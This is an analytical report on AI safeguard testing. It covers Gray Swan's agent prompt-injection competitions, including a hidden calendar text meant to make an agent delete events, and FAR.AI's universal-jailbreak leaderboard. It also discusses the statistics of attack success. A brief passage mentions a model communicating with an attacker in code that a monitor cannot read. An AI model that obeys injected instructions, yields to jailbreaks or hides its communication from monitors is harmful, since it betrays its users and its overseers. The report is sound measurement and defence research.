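The models played agents, which are assistants that act through software tools. Gray Swan simulated the tools. In each of 44 scenarios, the agent had a job and a set of rules, and the entrant had to make it break the rules. One agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the entrant had to get another patient's file. Another agent managed a calendar, and the entrant had to make it delete a year's events solely by hiding text in an event listing it would read.

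Most of these rules are ones a business sets for an agent it deploys, so breaking them is very different from getting help with a weapon. The prohibited content category, which includes malicious code and scams, is the closest to the misuse in AISI's expert tests. The competition is mainly evidence of how well models follow instructions when someone tries to get them to do otherwise.

For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. For others, three language models voted on whether the entrant had succeeded. Entrants could appeal a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Some attacks were wrongly counted as successes. For example, in a scenario where the rules banned French, one entrant got credit for making the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times. Since entrants had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted their attack,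 the remaining errors probably inflate the total number of successes.

Entrants broke every model in every scenario, but some models gave way much more often than others. The table shows seven of the 22.

| Model | Violations | Chats | Violations per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
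| GPT-4.5 | 2,446 | 94,850 | 2.58% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, with more reasoning | 3,029 | 63,831 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

### What 62,000 violations count

Across all 22 models, 3.5% of chats ended in a violation, or one in 29. Agents in ordinary use fail far less often, because most of what they read isn't an attack. If one in a million of the documents an assistant reads contained a hidden instruction, and 3.5% of those instructions worked, an attacker would hijack the assistant about once in 29 million documents.

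The 3.5% figure understates the chance of success for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the most robust model after about 47 attempts and the least robust after about ten. Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99%, so some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others can be broken quickly.

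The total also depends on how Gray Swan ran the competition. The company gave out $171,800 in prizes, including awards for the most violations and for speed, and offered the top ten entrants fast-tracked job interviews with the company and AISI. The ranking counted "unique" breaks, apparently one for each combination of model and scenario. Five people tied for first with 924, exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, so they had probably run out of combinations that counted. If Gray Swan had entered twice as many equally robust models, the same people would probably have produced many more violations.

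The top ten entrants, out of nearly 2,000, accounted for at least 14% of all violations. Entrants also learned as they went and reused what worked. In a later Gray Swan competition, one person submitted 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, across 21 scenarios and nine models. These count as 63 violations but arguably expose only one weakness. Entrants could also choose which models to attack and when to give up. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end, after people had had weeks to practise on other models, which may have inflated o3's rate of 2.50%.

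*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) cites both "100% attack success rates" and one violation every 25 chats. The first figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Each model faced an average of about 1,900 chats per scenario, so even if only one attack in 500 worked, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%.

The competition paper gives a third figure, an overall average of 12.7%, along with averages of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for instructions hidden in what the agent reads. The overall average is nearly four times the share of chats that ended in a violation. Both could be right if, for example, the average gives every scenario equal weight. Entrants need fewer chats to break the easy scenarios, so those scenarios count for less in the share of all chats.

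### One set of attacks for every model

The live success rates depend on both a model's robustness and the skill and persistence of its attackers. To hold the attacks constant, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful ones with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini). With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models.

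These rates are far higher than the live ones because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. Some attacks also transferred, meaning that they worked on models other than the one they were developed against. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that had beaten robust models tended to beat weaker ones too.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in the later competition, which had 464 entrants and 13 models. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in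 how models follow instructions. Selection may also explain some of the asymmetry, since an attack that gets past strong training will usually get past weaker training.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so a few good attacks can break many models, and the number of broken models is less informative than it seems. A test's difficulty therefore also depends on which models its attacks came from. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, but over 98% of the 2,679 came from attacks on other models, most of which were weaker. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally broken, so luck plays a part too.

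### Robustness and science scores

The UK AI Security Institute compared the average success rate of the curated 2025 attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. It found "minimal correlation", with an R² of 0.097.

R² measures how well a straight line through the points predicts one quantity from the other. It would be 1 if a model's GPQA score predicted its attack success rate perfectly, and 0 if the score were no help. Here R² is 0.097, so the line accounts for about 10% of the variance in attack success rate between models. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its attack success rate by only about 5%.

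Zou and colleagues report a negative relationship, so the R² corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31, meaning attacks worked slightly less often on more capable models. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, −0.64, between model size and attack success across seven models.

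The intervals below are rough calculations that treat each model as an independent observation. The first assumes that AISI's chart includes all 19 models.

| Comparison with attack success | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score, 2025 attacks | 19 | −0.31 | −0.67 to 0.17 |
| GPQA score, 2026 competition | 13 | −0.31 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
| Model size, 2026 study | 7 | −0.64 | −0.94 to 0.2 |

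All three intervals include zero, but they also include strong correlations. For the 2025 attacks, capability could account for as much as 45% of the variance. If the true correlation were −0.31, a study of 19 models would get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 80 models.

Pooling the two GPQA results gives an interval from −0.61 to 0.06, which weakly suggests that more capable models are somewhat more robust. The real interval is wider because models from one developer aren't independent, since they share training methods. A developer that invests in both capability and safety would also produce this correlation, even if neither caused the other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government account of the 2026 results, cautiously reports that robustness "did not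 correlate uniformly" with capability.

Comparisons between individual models are better evidence against the idea that robustness comes automatically with capability. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but entrants broke it slightly more often. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little more robust, while more reasoning didn't help o3-mini. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. (Some of that gap comes from scenarios involving screenshots, which Kimi couldn't process.)

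Capability may sometimes help the attacker. A smarter model may be better at spotting a trick, but it is also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions if it falls for one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) used a language model to grade the plans, articles and code that agents produced. Models whose work scored higher were also more likely to carry out harmful actions. AISI gives another example, in which an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't understand.

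Safeguards could still be improving over time despite these results. Zou and colleagues plotted attack success against release date and found little or no correlation, but their chart mixes developers. If one developer halved its attack success rate with every release while newcomers kept launching weak models, the overall trend could stay flat. The competitions also provide little evidence about classifiers, because the organisers of the 2026 round asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. A company could therefore be using better filters to protect each new release, even if the models themselves got no more robust.

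### The same attacks on newer models

Attacks succeeded in 3.5% of chats in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in the 2026 one. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show whether resistance improved or stayed the same. None of the models named in the 2025 results took part in the 2026 competition, which used only hidden instructions and usually required the agent's final reply to conceal what had happened. Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models each time, so future rounds will also be hard to compare.

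The reruns allow a fairer comparison. Of the 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because the researchers chose some of the attacks for having succeeded against it. But they took at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 succeeded against it again, so did about 36% of the others, compared with at most 19% against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore clearly better at resisting these attacks, though entrants had no chance to adapt their attacks to it.

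Another Gray Swan test compares successive models from two developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but only from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, attackers could probably break less than about 2.3% of all such scenarios.

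Sol's rate was 27.0% in the Gray Swan test that OpenAI reported for Astra, so the two companies presumably used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% in that test therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

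## The FAR.AI leaderboard: four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI avoided this problem by running the same attacks on models from four companies. It published the results on 29 July 2026 as the AI Security Leaderboard. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### 1,500 attacks on each model

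For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Combining the techniques gives more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from combinations that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model.

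FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search against every model would have cost too much.

FAR.AI used the attacks to make 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful aim more openly. The four models differed widely only under attack. When FAR.AI made the requests without an attack, trying each one ten times, Fable 5 answered none of the 360, Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15.

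Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain, with the same cutoff. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests per domain, where they had to meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold to count as universal.

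| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expertise helped more than FAR.AI's tenfold figure suggests, because the expert-guided pool was half the size of the random pool. An expert-guided attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

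The totals count attacks, not separate weaknesses. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls Grok's 448 jailbreaks "distinct", but many share techniques, so one fix might stop dozens of them.

### How reliable the grading was

Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer. One judged whether the model had complied, another whether the answer was relevant, and the third how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An attempt succeeded only if it passed all three. The graders didn't check whether the answer was correct.

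FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to test this system. It wrongly counted as successes 2.3% of the answers that people judged harmless, and it missed 23.6% of the real successes. Before the red-teamers rechecked some of their labels, the two error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. They rechecked only the 84 answers on which they and the graders had disagreed, and changed 18 labels to match the graders, so the recheck could only make the graders appear more accurate.

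Because the graders miss a quarter of successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold if the error rates were the same for every attack. The graders probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that the best attacks produce, since 385 of the 500 expert-guided attacks on Grok passed. Even so, FAR.AI is right that its counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

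A more worrying possibility is that the graders missed successful attacks on the two models with no recorded successes. FAR.AI checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after rechecking. This makes it unlikely that the graders missed many successes on those companies' models. But because the sample contained no successes, FAR.AI couldn't measure what share of successes the graders would miss.

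### What zero in 1,000 rules out

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean that nothing is there, but it does limit how common universal jailbreaks can be. If a share *p* of all the possible attacks were universal, the chance of drawing *n* attacks and finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

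Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 attacks, the limit is 0.3%.

The right value of *n* is 1,000, the number of attacks, because FAR.AI counts an attack once in its totals however many domains it works in. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, but many of those prompts repeat one attack with different requests, so they aren't independent draws. Using the number of prompts as *n* would make the limit look hundreds of times tighter.

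The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. On Gemini, 1.8% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks. If the rate were the same on Fable 5, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random attacks would be about one in 77 million.

A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million attacks. It also applies only to attacks that FAR.AI's procedure would recognise. If the graders and the early rounds together caught only half of the universal attacks, the limit would double to 0.6%.

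The same formula would give a limit of 0.6% for the expert-guided attacks, but it doesn't really apply to them because the red-teamer picked them on purpose. None of them was universal on Fable 5 or Sol, which is still informative because these combinations usually worked well on the other two models.

Neither result covers attacks from outside the pool. AISI's experts broke Sol's cyber safeguards in every round, but they had grey-box access and could adapt their attacks. FAR.AI sent ready-made attacks through the ordinary commercial interface. Sol can easily be very resistant to FAR.AI's kind of attack and still be breakable by AISI's.

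### From $58 to $14,200

FAR.AI estimates that finding one universal jailbreak with its toolkit costs about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. The press release reports a gap of "more than a hundredfold". The ranking is sound, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how FAR.AI calculated the costs.

For Grok and Gemini, it divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

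FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the other two models, so it estimated a minimum cost by modeling an attacker's search. The estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries needed to test an attack and the number of attacks tried before one works. It also adjusts for successful attacks that are near-copies of each other. FAR.AI used the rule of three to set the success rate at one universal jailbreak per 333 random attacks.

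The $14,200 is an average cost, assuming one success in 333 attacks. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but some would spend less. About a quarter would find a universal jailbreak within their first 100 attacks.

The $58 and the $14,200 therefore come from different calculations. Timm and colleagues also apply the search model to Grok and Gemini, which makes both look more expensive to break. Under it, excluding biology, where random search found nothing on either, breaking Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581.

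Even these figures may not be comparable with the $14,200. The attacker in the cost model tries each attack on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. Dropping failures early cuts the estimate for chemical jailbreaks on Grok from $719 to $102. An attacker who faced Fable 5 would also save money this way, because nearly every attack would fail the short test. Yet the paper gives the same $14,200 with or without the short test. If no attacker uses the short test, Fable 5 and Sol cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to break as Grok, and at least two to seven times as much as Gemini.

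FAR.AI's spending gives another rough check. It paid about $5 for each random attack on Gemini. At that price, 333 attacks would cost about $1,700, which is 29 times the $58 for Grok and six times the $278 for Gemini. Queries to Fable 5 and Sol may cost more, which would widen the gap.

These are all minimum gaps, and the real ones could be far larger. But the minimum also depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 2,000 random attacks on Fable 5 and found nothing, the estimate would have doubled to $28,400 without any change to the model.

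The calculation method can change which domain looks weakest. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was the cheapest domain on Grok, at $24. In the search model, it is the most expensive of the four domains with any finds, at $206. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants of each other, and simple division counts each one in full.

### Which subjects each company protects

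The launch post also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The paper doesn't support this. The $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

The table below shows the modelled cost of a universal jailbreak and the percentage of harmful requests that the developer's system rejected before the model started to answer. FAR.AI measured the rejections separately, by sending the requests without any jailbreak. The percentages average the two sets of requests.

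| Domain | Cost, Grok | Cost, Gemini | Rejected, Grok | Rejected, Gemini | Rejected, Sol | Rejected, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

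Google's system rejected almost every biological request but almost no others, and random search failed on Gemini only in biology. Grok's results are similar. Both companies seem to have an effective filter for biology but not equally good ones for the other subjects. This fits AISI's finding that biological safeguards are often much harder to bypass than others on the same model.

A system can also stop attacks without rejecting requests early. OpenAI's system let nearly all the chemical and explosives requests through at the early stage, but Sol still resisted every attack in those domains. Its refusal training or later monitors must have stopped them.

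The biology results need some caution because the graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and pass the three-quarters mark only about 8% of the time. FAR.AI did find ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so some attacks can pass. But random search could have missed several on any of the four models, so its results give no basis for ranking the models in biology.

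FAR.AI didn't test whether the models refuse harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't capture the downside of Fable 5's perfect record. Fable 5's classifiers were unusually cautious when it was released a month earlier. Sol's result is in some ways more impressive, because OpenAI's own tests found that it rarely refuses harmless biology requests.

### Other tests of the gap

Other testers have found a similar order. When the security company F5 added 16 models to its own ranking in August, Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026).

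The networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models, including earlier ones from the same four developers, and let its attackers respond to refusals over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports attack success rates of 11% to 16% for Claude models, nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. These attacks were closer than FAR.AI's to what a persistent person would do, so the gap between developers isn't just a product of FAR.AI's toolkit.

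Cisco's results also show how a fixed set of attacks can misrank a model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single-message attacks, but attacks that continued over several messages succeeded against it about 8% of the time, the lowest rate for any model tested. For more than half the models, attack success rates in the two tests differed by at least 15 percentage points.

Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so the model may be easier to break at lower levels.

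A very different test suggests that none of the four companies should be complacent. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chatbots refused at first, but the testers then got information that they judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests in two scenarios, enough to show that such failures happen but far too few to compare companies.

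### Would known defences close the gap?

FAR.AI thinks the weaker companies could fix the weaknesses it found without any scientific advance, because other developers already run defences against each class of attack involved.

FAR.AI has turned this argument into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks using the 67 techniques or readily discoverable combinations of them. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop, but passing doesn't certify that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly.

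Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, much like those around Sol. They also want developers to test combinations of jailbreak techniques, because a model that resists each technique alone may fail when an attacker combines them.

The best argument for FAR.AI's view is that two companies have already done it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of their defences and run them in products that millions of people use. Google's biology results also support the view, because they suggest the company can already build a good filter when it decides to. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, seems to have changed his mind about this. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, describes him as "fairly bearish" until recently about whether effective defences were possible.

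But FAR.AI tested finished products from the outside. It didn't add a defence to Grok and measure the difference, so it can't tell which layers matter most or what the full set would cost SpaceXAI to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that started today could copy the published designs quickly, but it would still have to find and fix its own system's weaknesses.

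The strong models may also have benefited from earlier testing by FAR.AI. In AI Frontiers, Gleave and his co-authors mention that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many leading developers, and the leaderboard paper refers to FAR.AI's testing of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI safeguards. If those companies fixed the problems FAR.AI reported, their models may do better on its leaderboard than against an equally skilled team that uses different methods. This would explain only part of the gap, since F5 and Cisco found a similar ranking.

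The standard sets no limit on over-refusal, so a developer could meet it in chemistry by blocking every question on the subject, which would be easy but would also block chemists' legitimate questions.

Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs Gray Swan AI, is less hopeful about safeguards in general. He said two months before the launch that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* quotes him as expecting this to remain a problem for some time. His view is compatible with FAR.AI's, because known defences could bring Grok and Gemini up to the level of Fable 5 and Sol while determined experts could still break all four.

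FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. FAR.AI doesn't report what they replied or whether SpaceXAI and Google fixed anything. Gleave's experience of reporting jailbreaks is mixed. The AI Frontiers article says developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, choose their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

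### From one ranking to a series

A ranking from July 2026 shows which models were harder to break that month, but not whether any company's safeguards had improved. A developer could rank first even if its safeguards had become weaker over the past year, as long as its competitors' were weaker still.

FAR.AI had tested some older models two weeks earlier, which allows three comparisons between a model and its predecessor. It found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of Fable 5 and Sol, so the test was too easy to show any improvement in the newer models. It found ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer Grok had a similar or larger number in each of the other four domains, and random search found more jailbreaks on it overall. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its biological safeguards without improving the rest.

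FAR.AI plans to add major new models as they come out and to revise its attacks as techniques change. Adding models would help to build a trend, but revising the attacks could make new results hard to compare with old ones. If the attacks had changed and Gemini's successor had five universal jailbreaks where Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, nobody could tell whether the drop came from better safeguards or from the new attacks. FAR.AI could solve this by running both the old and the new attacks on at least one model each time it revises them.

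FAR.AI can also draw a new set of 1,000 attacks from the same pool of 100 million for every release, so developers can't simply learn to block a published list, and success rates would still be comparable. Developers could still train against the 67 techniques, which would be a real but narrow improvement. With 1,000 attacks per model, a fall from 18 universal jailbreaks to eight would be just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Measuring progress on Fable 5 or Sol would take either far more attacks or stronger ones.

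FAR.AI doesn't appear to have announced a second round or a new set of attacks by early November. On 11 November, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still presented the July results for the same four models, two months after OpenAI began rolling out Astra.

Gray Swan AI has started something closer to a series. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for 54 models on its tests of chemical and biological safeguards by early December. The company runs new releases on the same benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards:

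| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model was about four times as easy to break as Astra in chemistry and twice as easy in biology. These ratios are much smaller than FAR.AI's, but that doesn't mean Google has been catching up, because Gray Swan counts single successes while FAR.AI counts attacks that work on most requests in a domain. Small differences in the first measure can become very large in the second. If an attack's chance of working on each request rose from 60% to 85%, for example, its chance of passing FAR.AI's final round of 72 requests would rise from under 1% to about 99%.

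These scores are for single attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened in Gray Swan's tests when the attacks continued.

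## Why the results do not form one trend line

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Sol and found none. Both results can be true because the organisations tested the model in very different ways.

AISI's experts had grey-box access and could change an attack after every failure, while FAR.AI sent prewritten attacks through the ordinary commercial interface. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that searching for attacks against a live model can work particularly well on the most robust models, where prewritten attacks tend to fail.

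This difference alone could explain the results. In the earlier two-layer example, one attack idea in 10,000 gets past both layers. If FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks were drawn at random from those ideas, there would be about an 86% chance that all of them would fail. An expert who could test each layer separately might need only 200 ideas to get past both.

The definitions of success also differ, so an attack could meet one and fail the other. Some of AISI's jailbreaks got Sol to carry out long hacking tasks with software tools. FAR.AI graded written answers to chat messages, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked on three quarters of the 72 requests in a domain.

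FAR.AI and AISI may not have tested the same safeguards. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, shortly after its launch. By then, OpenAI had already worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, so some of AISI's attacks might no longer have worked.

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make them take considerable time and effort to find. FAR.AI's result suggests that OpenAI has managed this against people who combine tricks from online forums. AISI's result better indicates what a skilled team with inside information can do. Neither result covers a skilled, patient attacker who has only the commercial interface and who may be the most realistic threat of the three.

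### What each case can address

The other evidence is just as hard to combine, because something besides the safeguards changed in almost every comparison.

| Evidence | What stayed the same | What changed | Which kind of improvement it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Models A and B | Testing team, biological misuse | System, perhaps developer, attackers' skill, use of a public attack | More effort for an adaptive attacker |
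| Anthropic's classifier rounds | Developer, basic method | Classifier, protected model, testers, rewards, threshold for success | More effort for an adaptive attacker |
| OpenAI's score tables | Developer, prompts within each test | Model, and how closely its training resembled the test | Mostly fewer successes for a fixed attack |
| AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Developer, testing team, cyber misuse | Safeguards, testers' knowledge of them | More effort for an adaptive attacker, if AISI published its times |
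| Gray Swan's competitions | Attacks, in the reruns | Models; in the live rounds, also entrants and scenarios | Fewer successes for a fixed attack |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Attacks, requests, graders | Developer and model | More developers protected and more harms covered, once there is a second round |

None of the six tests measures real-world harm. The tests that let experts adapt their attacks freely have the fewest observations. Most of the tests with thousands of observations use fixed attacks, so the most precise results are for the attackers who matter least.

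Converting everything into one unit, such as dollars, wouldn't help much, because the results come from different kinds of attack. If an expert costs $150 an hour, Model B's seven hours of skilled searching come to about $1,050. FAR.AI's minimum for Sol is $14,200, but that is for random attacks by a program. These figures don't show that Sol is 13 times as strong as Model B, and the same expert might break Sol for less than $1,050.

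### How the number of attempts changes a rate

Two testers can also attack the same model in the same way and report different rates because one of them tried more often. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a developer cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1%.

| Attempts allowed | Old model broken | New model broken | Apparent improvement |
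|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6-fold |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 6.7-fold |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6-fold |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | none |

The safeguard is ten times better in every row. A tester with a budget of 10,000 attempts would not detect this improvement, much as AISI's record of breaking every system doesn't show changes in how long the work took. The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/*p*, which rises from 100 to 1,000 regardless of the tester's budget. This is a good reason to report effort as well as success.

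The formula assumes that all requests are equally easy to get answered, but some real requests are easier than others. Imagine two models that each give a harmful answer to 10% of requests on the first attempt. The first has a 10% chance of answering any request on each attempt, while the second always answers the same tenth of requests and never answers the rest. After 50 attempts per request, an attacker would have answers to 99.5% of requests from the first model but only 10% from the second.

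In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. When they made the models' replies more random, the success rate for single attempts mostly stayed at about 20%. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose a lot, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

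They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A 2023 jailbreak paper made this kind of comparison. It reported that its method succeeded 89% of the time and a rival 31%, but its method got 392 attempts at each request and the rival got one.

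Repetition can even make a jailbreak unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one answer to 83% of them. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods with about as many attempts, and its best result on the same model was 88%. (The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little.)

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the same Llama 2 model answered none of 50 harmful requests when asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times, a language model that graded the replies counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those successes may be grading errors, because the chance of at least one error also grows with the number of replies graded. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one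 in a batch of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time.

In a commercial product, the developer also has some control over *k*. If the developer bans accounts after ten suspicious attempts, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts must open about 100 accounts, even though *p* is unchanged. Tests that leave out account bans do not measure this protection.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three models and graded the results in several ways. A program that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96% of translation-based attacks as successful, but a language model that judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer counted only 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies were just the request translated back into English. A researcher who switched from the first grader to the second between one year and the next could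 report a 36-fold improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

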